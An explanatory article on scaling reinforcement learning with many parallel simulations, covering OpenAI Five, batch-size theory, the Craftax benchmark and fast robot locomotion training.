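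OpenAI's machines read the positions, health and items of the units directly from the game as numbers. Learning from the picture on the screen, as Karpathy's Pong program did, would have taken much more computation. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that just drawing the pixels would take thousands of GPUs, and Berner and colleagues write that it would have multiplied the computation many times over.

This choice also gave the program an advantage, because it received everything its team was allowed to know at every step, while a person has to click around the map and open menus to find the same information. Its reaction time raised a similar complaint, since the June 2018 version responded in 80 milliseconds on average, much faster than a person. The final version took 217 milliseconds, close to the 250 typical for people. Berner and colleagues don't think the remaining differences significantly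 bias the comparison with human players.

### The matches of 2019

OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in August 2018. OpenAI kept training the same policy through more than twenty changes to the game or the network, and by April 2019 it had received eight times as much training computation. On April 13 it played OG, the reigning world champions, and won both games, in about 38 and 21 minutes.

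OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five to see whether determined opponents could exploit weaknesses that two wins couldn't rule out. Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against the program. It won 99.4% of them and lost the other 42 to 29 teams, some of which beat it more than once.

The 99.4% win rate counts abandoned games as wins. Players abandoned 3,140 games, sometimes right after the teams had chosen their heroes. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. The 99.4% is a share of games, though Berner and colleagues also describe it as a share of human players.

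The program played a limited version of the game. It and its human opponents had to choose from the same 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts chose which items to buy and which to keep at hand, set the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and controlled the courier that delivers items. The item lists varied at random during training, partly according to what people usually buy, and this was the system's only use of human games.

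The effect of the hero limit is unclear. In a test of early training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the program played them about as well as the top 5% of human players and did not reach professional level in time for the match. OpenAI wasn't sure why, but suggested the network might be too small or the new heroes might need more training.

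DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft II in 2019, also trained on many matches in parallel, but it relied on human games and a more varied set of opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that each of its 12 agents trained on 16,000 matches at once, or 192,000 in all. The agents began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, which alone put them above 84% of ranked players. They then trained in a league where some agents, called exploiters, existed only to find weaknesses in the others. The league was meant to keep training from going in circles, as plain self-play can when one strategy beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. AlphaStar's learner used each piece of experience twice, with a correction that reduces the influence of actions the current policy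 has become less likely to take. After 44 days, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of players. They played the full game through a camera view like a person's and with a limit on their rate of actions, which Vinyals and colleagues contrast with OpenAI Five's simplified rules.

### Rerun: a better player in two months

OpenAI Five trained for ten months, during which the team kept changing the game settings, the network and the training code. To find out how long training would take without those changes, OpenAI trained a new policy, called Rerun, from random parameters with the final versions of all three. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the original's optimizer computation, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

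Berner and colleagues give the end date of Rerun, which started on May 18, 2019, as June 12 in their main text and July 12 in an appendix. The July date must be right, because Rerun took two months and its training schedule includes a change on day 42, which is after June 12.

Rerun also appears to have needed much less play than the original run. With 51,200 CPUs each running one match at half speed, it would have generated about 70 years of Dota 2 a day, or roughly 3,900 years over 55 days. Counting from the learner's side gives a similar total of about 3,700 years, based on around 56,000 versions, each made of 32 updates on 983,040 steps. Either figure is less than a tenth of the original run's 45,000 years, though OpenAI may have counted the original total differently.

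Rerun began with settings the team had found during the first ten months, just as AlphaZero began with search settings from AlphaGo Zero, so its result doesn't mean that OpenAI could have beaten the champions in two months from scratch. It does show that much of the original run's practice went into a policy that was learning a changing game, and that the same algorithm could reach a higher level with far fewer years of play.

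## How much faster training gets as copies are added

OpenAI ran more than 100,000 matches of Dota 2 at once and put about a million steps into each update. Updates run one after another, so running more matches could shorten training only if each update improved the policy more, so that fewer were needed. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI published a formula for how many updates a larger batch saves and how much extra experience it requires.

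### Why a larger batch gives a better update

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's current parameters raises the expected reward fastest. Computing it exactly would require every match the policy could possibly play, so the learner estimates it from the steps in a batch. As with Pong, a bigger batch gives a more reliable estimate, and four times as much experience cuts the typical error in half.

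Eventually the estimate is so close to the true gradient that another batch would give nearly the same direction, and doubling the batch adds little. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, defined a number that marks roughly where this happens, the gradient noise scale:

noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the true gradient, and |G|² is its squared length. tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient estimates from single steps, meaning their average squared distance from G. Averaging B steps divides this variance by B, so the squared error of a batch, relative to |G|², is the noise scale divided by B.

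Suppose the noise scale is 10,000 steps. With a batch of 100 steps, the typical error is ten times as long as the gradient, so the update goes mostly in a random direction. With 10,000 steps, the error and the gradient are equally long, and with a million steps, the error is a tenth as long as the gradient.

A learner with a noisy estimate also has to make smaller changes. The gain from moving along the gradient grows in proportion to the size of the move, but the harm from overshooting and from moving in wrong directions grows with its square. McCandlish and colleagues calculated the best size of move for each batch size and the progress it makes:

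progress per update = greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale / B)

A batch one-tenth the size of the noise scale makes about 9% of the greatest possible progress. A batch equal to the noise scale makes 50%, and a batch ten times the noise scale makes about 91%.

Measuring the noise scale takes almost no extra computation when many machines share the work, because each machine already computes a gradient estimate from its own part of the batch before the machines average them. Noise makes the separate estimates longer than their average. Suppose the estimates, each based on 1,000 steps, have a squared length of 11, and their average over 100 machines has a squared length of 1.1. Noise then accounts for 10 of the first figure and 0.1 of the second, so the true gradient has a squared length of 1 and the noise scale is 10,000.

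### The trade-off between updates and experience

A whole training run consists of many updates, and the formula for a run relates their number, S, to the total experience, E:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of updates a learner would need to reach a given skill with an unlimited batch, and E_min is the experience it would need with very small batches. The fraction by which updates exceed S_min, multiplied by the fraction by which experience exceeds E_min, always equals 1, so a learner can get close to one minimum only by moving away from the other.

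The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min, and the theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale averaged over the run. At the critical batch size, training needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum experience. At ten times that size, it needs only 1.1 times the minimum number of updates but 11 times the minimum experience.

In a hypothetical example, a learner needs at least 10,000 updates and at least 100 million steps, so its critical batch size is 10,000 steps. Each copy plays 100 steps per update, and each round of playing and updating takes one second regardless of the number of copies.

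| Copies | Batch size | Updates | Total steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 110,000 | 110 million | 31 hours |
| 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 million | 5.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 billion | 3.1 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 10,100 | 10.1 billion | 2.8 hours |

Going from 10 copies to 100 shortens training by about 25 hours and uses less than twice as much experience, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 shortens it by 15 minutes and uses nine times as much.

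This learner needs at least 10,000 updates, which take about 2.8 hours, no matter how many copies run. Its builders could train it faster only by shortening each round, with a quicker simulator or faster chips, or by finding an algorithm that learns more from each update.

### From Atari to Dota

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image recognition, language and games. For Atari, they trained agents with the A2C algorithm on seven games. Each copy played five steps per update, and they changed the batch size by changing the number of copies. They picked the best learning rate for each batch size and recorded how many updates and steps each run took to reach several scores. The results mostly followed the formula, but they were noisy because the researchers did not average several runs. Some games, such as Beam Rider, did not fit the formula at very small batch sizes.

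The table gives their figures for games, in observations, meaning the input to the policy at one step.

| Game | Noise scale, early in training | Noise scale, run average | Critical batch size, run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Atari games | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 | 400 to 8,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Dota 2, five against five | 100,000 | 24 million | over 8 million (estimate) |

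At five steps per copy, the Atari figures mean that it takes between 80 and 1,600 copies to reach the critical batch size. Pong was by far the easiest of the seven games to learn.

The noise scale predicts the critical batch size only roughly. It was too high for Atari and ten times too low for one-against-one Dota, and McCandlish and colleagues could not explain the differences. For the five-a-side game, they could not afford the training runs needed to find the critical batch size, so they used the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was running as a lower bound. They measured a noise scale of at least 10 million for that game.

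Harder games can use more copies because their steps differ more from one another. In Pong, almost every point trains the policy to move the paddle to the ball. Dota 2 has fights, retreats and attacks on buildings by many combinations of heroes, so a batch needs many steps to cover them all. Long delays between actions and their rewards add more noise. The noise scale also grows during training, because the gradient shrinks once the policy has learned the obvious behaviors, while the noise stays about the same.

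Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured how task length affects the noise scale. They trained policies to swing up a simulated pendulum and to make a simulated two-legged robot run, and gave the reward only at the end of each attempt. When they lengthened the attempts from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale of a learner that judges every action by the final reward rose from 13 attempts to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the robot. Because each attempt was also 40 times longer, the noise scale measured in steps grew more than a thousandfold in both tasks.

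McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale was about a thousand times larger for Dota than for Atari, but the number of updates needed to train a policy did not increase by as much. They drew the hopeful conclusion that much of the extra computation for harder tasks may be work that machines can do at the same time.

### What the formula assumes

McCandlish and colleagues write that their derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions" but that the results are still a useful guide. The main assumptions are these:

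- The steps in a batch are independent samples. Steps from the same match are not, and copies that all start together can produce similar play.
- The learning rate is the best one for each batch size. Larger batches usually need a higher rate.
- The best change for the next update is also best for the whole run. Sometimes a little noise helps in the long run.
- Near the current parameters, a simple quadratic curve describes how performance changes.
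- The curve bends equally in every direction. The simple noise scale above needs this assumption, and a more exact version, which is harder to measure, does not.

Reinforcement learning complicates this because the experience changes as the policy does. The theory describes one update at a time, and the formula for a whole run averages over many policies.

### Eight times the batch in Dota 2

Berner and colleagues later tested batch size in the five-a-side game, comparing a batch of 122,880 timesteps with one of 983,040, the size used for Rerun. For the larger batch they used eight times as many machines, both for playing and for updating, so that the extra data was new play rather than reused play. The larger batch reached a rating of 175 in 2.5 times fewer updates, but each update used eight times as much experience, so it needed about 3.2 times as much experience in total.

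The larger batch fell short of the nearly eightfold speedup that Berner and colleagues had hoped for. But they estimate that Rerun would have taken at least five months with the smaller batch, instead of two.

The formula gives a critical batch size for this result. The number of updates is proportional to 1 + B_crit / B, so:

1 + B_crit / 122,880 = 2.5 × (1 + B_crit / 983,040)

The critical batch size works out to about 270,000 timesteps. If that held for the whole of training, Rerun's batch was already 3.7 times the critical size, and even unlimited copies would have shortened its two months of training by only about a fifth.

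The fitted critical size is far below the noise scale of 24 million, partly because the units differ. Each timestep contains five heroes' observations, and McCandlish and colleagues probably counted them separately, since their lower bound of 8 million exceeds the number of timesteps in any batch OpenAI used. Counted that way, the fitted value is about 1.3 million observations, still a factor of 18 below the noise scale. If the critical size had been 24 million observations, the larger batch would have made training 6.8 times as fast, instead of 2.5 times.

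Most of the rest may be due to the stage of training. A rating of 175 comes early in training, and the noise scale started at only 100,000 and rose from there. The fitted value lies between the starting value and the average, as expected if the critical batch size grows with skill. Berner and colleagues saw the same trend in their test, where the larger batch helped more at 175 than at 100. They call the results inconclusive for most of training.

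OpenAI also kept the same learning rate for both batch sizes, to save money. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a language model on mathematics problems, using batches of whole answers instead of game steps. When they doubled the batch from 128 problems to 256 and raised the learning rate to match, the model reached the target score in 60 updates instead of 120. With the learning rate unchanged, it took 100. Based on that smaller saving, the formula would give a critical size of only about 64 problems, even though with adjusted learning rates the number of updates kept falling in proportion to batch size up to 1,024 problems. The Dota figure of 270,000 could be too low for the same reason, and the published results do not separate this effect from that of early training.

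### Newer tests of the 2018 account

The full set of runs by Li and colleagues mostly supports the formula. Raising the batch from 128 problems to 1,024 cut the updates needed to reach the target from 120 to 15 and used the same number of answers. At 2,048 and 4,096 problems, the model needed 1.6 times as many answers. The formula predicts a gradual rise instead of a jump, but the researchers tested the model only at intervals, which may have hidden a gradual rise.

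Li and colleagues ran all of this on a fixed set of machines, so larger batches took longer to produce. The eightfold batch needed an eighth of the updates but cut training time only from 11.9 hours to 8.4, and training with the batch of 2,048 problems took 14.7 hours. Fewer updates save a lot of time only when the team also adds machines.

Wei and colleagues identify a limit that the 2018 account leaves out. Researchers call the reward-predicting output of networks like OpenAI Five's a critic. A critic reduces noise, but its predictions contain errors, and averaging more steps does not remove them. Wei and colleagues measure how well an update's direction matches the true gradient on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

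match = c / √(1 + noise scale / B)

The ceiling c is the match that an unlimited batch would reach. Suppose a learner with a critic has a ceiling of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000 attempts, while a learner without one has a ceiling of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000. The learner with the critic has the higher match at a batch of 1,000 (0.57 to 0.45) but the lower match at 16,000 (0.78 to 0.89). In the control tasks, the formula predicted the measured matches closely, and at the largest batches the learner without a critic led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. How much a team gains from extra copies therefore depends on both its algorithm and the task.

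The assumption of independent samples matters in practice too. The gains from extra simulated robots shrank in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* because all the copies restarted together and so were always at the same stage of the task. When the copies started at different stages, adding more kept reducing wall-clock time beyond 6,000 copies. McCandlish and colleagues did something similar with Atari in 2018, moving each copy forward by a random number of steps, up to 500, before training.

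*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) confirmed on ten Atari games that the noise scale rises during training. With a larger network than usual, raising the batch from 4,096 steps to 16,384 lowered the score on seven of the ten games. That fits the 2018 account, because every run got the same 20 million steps, and a batch above the critical size wastes some of them.

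Park then increased the batch size as the policy stabilized, measuring stability by how often an update changed the policy's preferred action. This did better than setting the batch size from the noise scale on seven of the ten games, though some of the differences are small and each game had only three runs. Park writes that the method beat every alternative on eight games, but in the published scores it ranks first on only five.

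The noise scale is a poor guide to batch size for learners that predict the value of each action and train on stored experience, such as DDQN and SAC. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports little correlation for these learners between the estimated critical batch size and the batch size that worked best. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *WarpSAC* that such learners may also need different settings when thousands of simulated robots supply the data.

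More copies can also change how good a policy eventually becomes, which the formula does not cover because it assumes that every batch size can reach the target. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) varied the number of copies in a maze task while keeping total steps the same. More copies meant fewer, larger updates, and results generally improved, although by the formula a larger batch can at best match a smaller one on the same experience.

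*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why PPO stops improving. PPO collects a round of play, uses it to make many small updates to the policy, and then collects more. If the policy changes too much between rounds, and each round contains too little play to show which changes are good, the policy jumps around near a good solution without settling. In the paper's experiments, limiting the changes more strictly got a stalled policy learning again, and loosening the limit made it worse.

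Adding copies fixes both problems, because each round contains more play and PPO's built-in limit allows less change per step of experience. Beukman and colleagues tried this on Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated physics puzzles. With the usual settings, including 2,048 copies, the policy stopped improving before ten billion steps and later got worse. With more than a million copies on 128 graphics processors, the policy was still improving at a trillion steps.

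In other tests, the most reliable way to use the extra play was to make more updates of the same size, which keeps the number of sequential updates high. The largest Kinetix runs used more updates and also made each one 16 times as large, giving up some learning efficiency to save wall-clock time.

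## Craftax: billions of cheap steps and learners that stall

Craftax is a survival and dungeon game that researchers at the University of Oxford and University College London built for reinforcement learning. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) present it as a way for groups with little computing power to study long, complicated games. A learner can train on a billion steps in about an hour on one graphics card. Many learners have used that practice poorly, and some stopped improving before learning most of the game.

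### The game

Craftax extends Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and has to keep eating, drinking and sleeping. Crafter takes place on a single 64-by-64 grid, while Craftax has nine floors joined by ladders, running from the surface through caves, dungeons and floors of fire and ice to a final boss. For every attempt, the game generates new floors and reshuffles the effects of its colored potions, so a player cannot memorize either.

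A player earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement in a run. Matthews and colleagues list 65 achievements, worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on difficulty, and the maximum reward is 226. The player loses 0.1 points for each health point lost and earns them back by recovering. One of the researchers, who knew the rules well and had unlimited time to think before each move, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in one run for the first time.

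The standard Crafter test allows a learner only 1 million steps, so it mostly measures sample efficiency. Craftax also has a 1-million-step test, but its main test allows 1 billion.

### Thousands of games in one array

Craftax runs entirely on the GPU, so data doesn't have to travel between chips at every step, as it did in OpenAI Five. Matthews and colleagues wrote it in JAX, a library that compiles Python code for GPUs and TPUs.

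The GPU stores the state of 4,096 copies of the game in arrays with one row per copy. One column might hold every player's health, and others hold positions, map squares and tools. At each step, the policy reads 4,096 rows of observations, each with 8,268 numbers, and returns 4,096 actions. The game code then applies the rules to all rows together and writes the next state into the same memory, where the learner can use it for the next update.

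A GPU is fast when it does the same calculation on every row of data, so the game has to be written to fit that. Arrays cannot grow during play, so each copy of the game has a fixed number of slots for creatures. The GPU calculates moves for every slot and ignores the results for empty ones. Where ordinary code would choose between two branches, the GPU computes both and keeps the result it needs.

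This takes a lot of computation when a player dies, because the copy then needs nine new floors. With the usual method, the GPU would generate a new world for every copy at every step and throw away more than 99% of them. Craftax generates one new world for every 16 copies and gives them to the copies that need them, which roughly doubles the speed. With 1,024 copies and attempts that last 200 steps on average, about five copies restart at each step, and 64 worlds are ready. The chance that more than 64 copies restart at once is below one in ten billion.

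Matthews and colleagues measured speeds on one machine with an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. The speeds account for the time spent choosing actions and learning, except for MineRL, a Minecraft simulator, which they ran with random actions and no learning. The last column is calculated from the speeds.

| Game | Copies | Steps per second | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
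| Craftax-Classic (Crafter rewritten for the GPU) | 4,096 | 405,618 | 41 minutes |
| Craftax | 4,096 | 266,961 | 62 minutes |
| Procgen (small generated games) | 1,024 | 7,638 | 1.5 days |
| NetHack (the dungeon game that inspired Craftax) | 64 | 5,628 | 2.1 days |
| Crafter | 1,024 | 1,580 | 7.3 days |
| MineRL | 8 | 133 | 87 days |

A newer version written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors, trained at 796,000 steps per second on a card where the JAX version reached 107,000 (brycelelbach, 2026, *craftax.cu autocuda results*). Further tuning and a bigger card raised this to 3 million, enough for a billion steps in under six minutes.

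Simple games can also reach such speeds on a CPU. *PufferLib 2.0* (2025) describes 12 small games written in C that each run at more than a million steps per second on a single CPU core. Training on them runs at 300,000 to 1.2 million steps per second with one RTX 4090.

### One card and the 2018 clusters

The researchers took about five steps per second when they played Craftax. At that pace, a billion steps would take more than six years of nonstop play, and one GPU generates about 146 years of play per day. OpenAI's 2018 system needed 128,000 CPU cores and 256 optimizer GPUs to generate 180 years of Dota 2 per day. The 5,000 chips that played AlphaZero's training games made about 125,000 chess moves per second, less than half the rate at which one GPU runs Craftax steps.

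The steps are very different, however. AlphaZero evaluated its network 800 times for each move, and OpenAI Five's final network had 159 million parameters, while the first Craftax policies had four layers of 512 units. A small laboratory can now get as much practice as the 2018 projects did, but only with a simple game and a small network.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

More steps alone were almost enough to solve Craftax-Classic. An ordinary PPO policy with a memory layer earned about 90% of the maximum reward after a billion steps, which took 51 minutes. It reliably completed 20 of the 22 achievements, sometimes collected a diamond, and almost never grew and ate a plant.

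Far more practice on the same game did not solve it. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO run of 100 billion steps in which the gains began to shrink at around 10 billion. The policy saved at that point collected a diamond in 35% of 10,000 new attempts.

The full game was much harder. After a billion steps, the 2024 policies had learned most of the basic achievements, and the ones with memory had learned some of the intermediate ones. None made progress on the two hardest groups. Matthews and colleagues then trained a policy with memory for 10 billion steps. Its reward barely rose, and it still did not get past the first floor below the surface.

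The best Craftax agent still averaged only 18% of the maximum reward when *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) appeared in November 2025. Three months later, *CODE-SHARP* (2026) noted that, to its researchers' knowledge, no trained algorithm had got past the first four of the nine floors.

*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) reports a policy that raised the record sharply, to 162 points, or 71% of the maximum. It crafts armor, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to the fire realm, the seventh floor from the top. The policy has 14 million parameters and an LSTM memory layer, and it was trained with PPO from random parameters for 20 billion steps, or about 127 years of play at human speed. At the 2024 rate, that many steps would take 21 hours on one card, and probably longer with a network of that size.

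The extra steps alone are very unlikely to explain this jump. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion steps did almost nothing for the 2024 policy, and Cornelisse used only twice that many. Both policies were trained with PPO and had a memory layer, though the 2024 policy used a simpler type called a GRU. The new network wasn't enormously larger either, since the first layer of the 2024 network already had about 4.2 million parameters (8,268 inputs times 512 units). Most of the gain therefore probably came from how Cornelisse set up the network and its training, which let the policy benefit from extra steps that had barely helped the earlier one. These totals don't show how much each change contributed, or how well the same learner would do with a billion steps.

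Better learners have also raised scores after very little practice. *Craftax* reported that agents given 1 million steps, which one card can generate in about four seconds, progressed only on the most basic achievements. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports that a learner with a world model reached 7.1% of the maximum return after 1 million steps, more than a third of the best score from six months earlier.

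### Too little exploration

A policy can only learn from rewards it finds. To see how many it would find at the start of training, Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 attempts of up to 10,000 steps each. The network completed only 14 of the 67 achievements in Cornelisse's count. It placed a stone in about 1% of attempts and entered the dungeon in 0.4%.

More copies help with events like these. In 4,096 attempts, an untrained policy would enter the dungeon about 16 times, which gives the learner something to reinforce. But when an achievement depends on a long chain of earlier ones, more copies don't help until the policy has learned most of the chain.

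A policy can also learn from its rewards not to explore. In early versions of Craftax, every achievement was worth one point. Policies that went down to the dungeon usually died quickly, so they learned to stay on the surface. Matthews and colleagues then made the harder achievements worth more. Early OpenAI Five policies similarly learned to avoid the monster Roshan.

A common remedy is to give the policy a bonus for finding something new. One method, random network distillation, trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed, random one. The trained network's errors are larger in unfamiliar situations, and the size of the error becomes the bonus. Matthews and colleagues tested this and two other bonuses for a billion steps, and none improved on ordinary PPO. One, E3B, which rewards variety within a single attempt, significantly lowered the score, although it was the best at eating plants.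 The researchers suspect that Craftax's normal rewards were already frequent enough and that the bonuses were a distraction.

Choosing the worlds a policy practices in worked a little better. Prioritized level replay repeats worlds where the policy seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score. It was the only such method tested that clearly beat training on random worlds.

### Worn-out networks or oversized updates

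Plateaus also appear in tasks with plenty of rewards, where exploration should be easy. One explanation is plasticity loss, in which the network loses its ability to learn because early training leaves its parameters in a state that later updates can hardly improve.

Beukman and colleagues instead trace some plateaus to changes in the policy that are too large for the amount of play in each round. They tested this with 512 simulated two-dimensional robots, each of which had to reach a goal. For these tests, the researchers mostly used a variant of PPO that limits how far the policy moves from a running average of recent parameters, instead of from the version that played the latest round:

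θ_ref ← β × θ_ref + (1 − β) × θ

Here θ is the current set of parameters, θ_ref is the reference, and β sets how slowly the reference follows. The reference is on average 1/(1 − β) − 1 updates old, so a β of 1,024/1,025 gives an average age of 1,024 updates. An older reference restrains the policy more.

When the reference was 8 updates old, the policy's success rate stalled early. The policy was still improving slowly at the end of its billion steps when the reference was 4,096 updates old. A reference 256 updates old avoided both problems. Trying five learning rates, with and without gradual decay, did not fix the stall in policies with the youngest reference.

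In these tasks, at least, plasticity loss did not cause the stalls. The stalled policies were still changing a great deal between rounds, which is unexpected in a network that has lost its ability to learn. When the researchers took a policy that had stalled with a reference 16 updates old and switched it to one 256 updates old, it caught up with the policies that had used 256 from the start.

The same thing happens in a problem simple enough to calculate. Beukman and colleagues had a program look for the lowest point of a 50-dimensional bowl by moving downhill, with random noise added to every measurement of the slope. With their noise level, the average squared distance from the bottom eventually settles at

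9η / (4 × (1 − η))

where η is the step size. With η = 0.9, the typical distance is 4.5, and more time doesn't reduce it. With η = 0.1 it is 0.5. With η = 0.003 it would be only about 0.08, but after the 300 steps in the experiment the program would have covered only about 84% of the way there. Averaging four times as many measurements, as more copies allow, would halve all three final distances.

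Extra passes over the same round of play can do similar damage, because they let the policy move further without new data. When Beukman and colleagues set a loose limit on policy change, more passes made stalling more likely. With a strict limit, too few passes made learning slow.

They combined the two quantities into a ratio of the amount of play to the amount of change in the policy. In runs of 100 million to 10 billion steps, the best ratio was higher for longer runs. Settings that work best in a short test can therefore make a long run stall.

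This may partly explain what happened in the 10-billion-step Craftax run in 2024. Matthews and colleagues had tuned their PPO settings on runs of a billion steps. In both the shorter and longer runs, the reward rose faster near the end, which they attributed to the schedule that lowers the learning rate. A policy that had been jumping around a good solution would behave this way once its updates became small enough for it to settle. But Beukman and colleagues did not test Craftax, and they limit their analysis to tasks with frequent rewards, so exploration could still have been the main obstacle on the deeper floors.

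Beukman and colleagues trained on the Kinetix physics puzzles, concentrating on those the policy solved about half the time. Extra copies of the simulation helped most on the largest and most varied puzzles, while 65,000 copies seemed to be enough for the smallest. Extra GPUs also let the system search more puzzles for suitable ones, but the researchers checked that this alone did not prevent stalling. More steps helped only when the learner also used more play for each update.

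A better setting can also raise scores without extra steps. On five simulated robot-arm and robot-hand tasks, an earlier project had used about 98,000 steps for each PPO update. Beukman and colleagues went back to about 16,000, so PPO made more updates from the same amount of play. This change alone made PPO do much better across the five tasks over the same 10 billion steps.

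## Robots and cars trained in parallel simulators

A chess simulator reproduces the game exactly, so a program that plays well in it also plays well against real opponents. A robot simulator only approximates the real task, because it models floors, motors and collisions with equations, and a traffic simulator must also model other drivers. A policy can do well in simulation and still fall over on a real floor. Running more copies doesn't fix this by itself, because every copy contains the same errors.

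### A four-legged robot that learned to walk in minutes

Earlier walking policies for four-legged robots took 12 to 120 hours to train in simulation, and OpenAI spent several months training a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used a single workstation graphics card to train a four-legged robot called ANYmal. It learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and to cross stairs, slopes and scattered obstacles in under 20 minutes.

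The card ran both the simulator and the learner, as Craftax later did. In each round it simulated 4,096 robots for 24 time steps of a fiftieth of a second each. PPO then updated the policy on all 98,304 steps and discarded them before the next round. After 1,500 rounds, each robot had walked for 12 minutes, which adds up to about 34 days across all the robots. The run took just under 20 minutes, including the pauses for learning, so each simulated robot moved more slowly than a real one. As with OpenAI Five, the speed came entirely from the number of copies.

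Rudin and colleagues arranged the terrain in levels of difficulty, as in a video game. A robot that walked off its eight-meter square began its next attempt on harder ground, and one that covered less than half its target distance went back to easier ground.

They also varied the number of robots while keeping the batch size fixed. Training time fell almost in proportion up to about 4,000 robots, after which the gains shrank. With too many robots, the policy got much worse because each robot contributed only a fraction of a second of walking per round. PPO needs several consecutive steps to evaluate an action, and it worked poorly with fewer than about 25. With too few robots, the policy was also slightly worse, because consecutive steps of one robot are nearly identical and the batch was less varied.

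### Making every copy a little different

The standard way to prepare a policy for real hardware is domain randomization, which gives each copy of the simulation slightly different physics. Rudin and colleagues randomized the ground friction for each robot, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved the robots every ten seconds. The policy doesn't receive the friction value, so it has to find a gait that works on all the simulated floors, and that gait should then work on a real floor too.

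This protects only against errors that the researchers anticipated and varied widely enough. The real ANYmal builds a map of the ground from laser scans, and that map was much worse than the simulated one. The robot still climbed stairs, but Rudin and colleagues had to limit its speed to 0.6 meters per second.

Randomization also makes the task harder to learn. On humanoid robots, which have more joints and fall more easily, it raised training time back to several hours. In December 2025, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues reported in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that they had trained walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090. They varied the robots' mass, the friction, the strength of the motor response and the delay before an action took effect, and pushed the robots every few seconds on a mix of flat and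 rough ground.

Saving a few hours matters because engineers usually have to train a policy, watch it fail on the hardware, correct the simulator and train again. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues write in *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) that rewards need the same trial and error, since a robot often earns its reward in a way nobody wanted. ANYmal, for example, sometimes learned to walk while dragging a leg, so Rudin and colleagues had to adjust the rewards. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten reward terms, where 20 or more are common, partly so that they could test changes quickly.

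Short training times don't guarantee good results on hardware, especially in tasks with a lot of contact. Zakka and colleagues trained a robot hand for 30 minutes to turn a cube to new positions. In ten real trials it managed between one and 27 turns in a row before failing, with a median of 3.5, and the cube often got wedged between the fingers and the palm. A robot arm pushing a block into place succeeded in about 86% of 35 trials. An arm that picked up a small block using camera images succeeded in all 12 trials, but the researchers had restricted it to a single plane.

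### Cheap steps and the choice of algorithm

PPO learns little from each step, but this hardly matters when a graphics card can produce a hundred million steps in minutes. PPO is also stable and easy to tune, so it became the standard algorithm for training robots in simulation. In a comparison by Hamed and colleagues, PPO often beat SAC, an off-policy algorithm (one that reuses stored experience), but SAC had only one copy of the simulator.

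*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a version of SAC on 1,024 parallel copies of the simulator. It keeps the most recent 10 million steps in memory. For every 1,024 new steps it makes two updates, each on 2,048 steps drawn from memory, so it uses each step about four times on average. Conventional off-policy learners make at least one update per new step, while FlashSAC makes about one per 500 and uses a much larger network and larger batches so that each update achieves more.

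Off-policy learners have a reputation for instability because of how they learn the value of an action. The critic, which predicts future reward, trains toward this target:

y = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, Q is the critic's own prediction and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the critic overestimates the value of some action, the mistake enters the targets for the preceding steps and can grow with each update. Larger networks make this worse. FlashSAC counters it by limiting the size of the network's parameters, internal signals and updates.

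Kim and colleagues then trained policies for a real G1 with both algorithms, using the same rewards and randomization. On flat ground, FlashSAC needed about 20 minutes to produce stable walking, and PPO needed about three hours. Climbing real 15-centimeter stairs took about four hours of training with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO.

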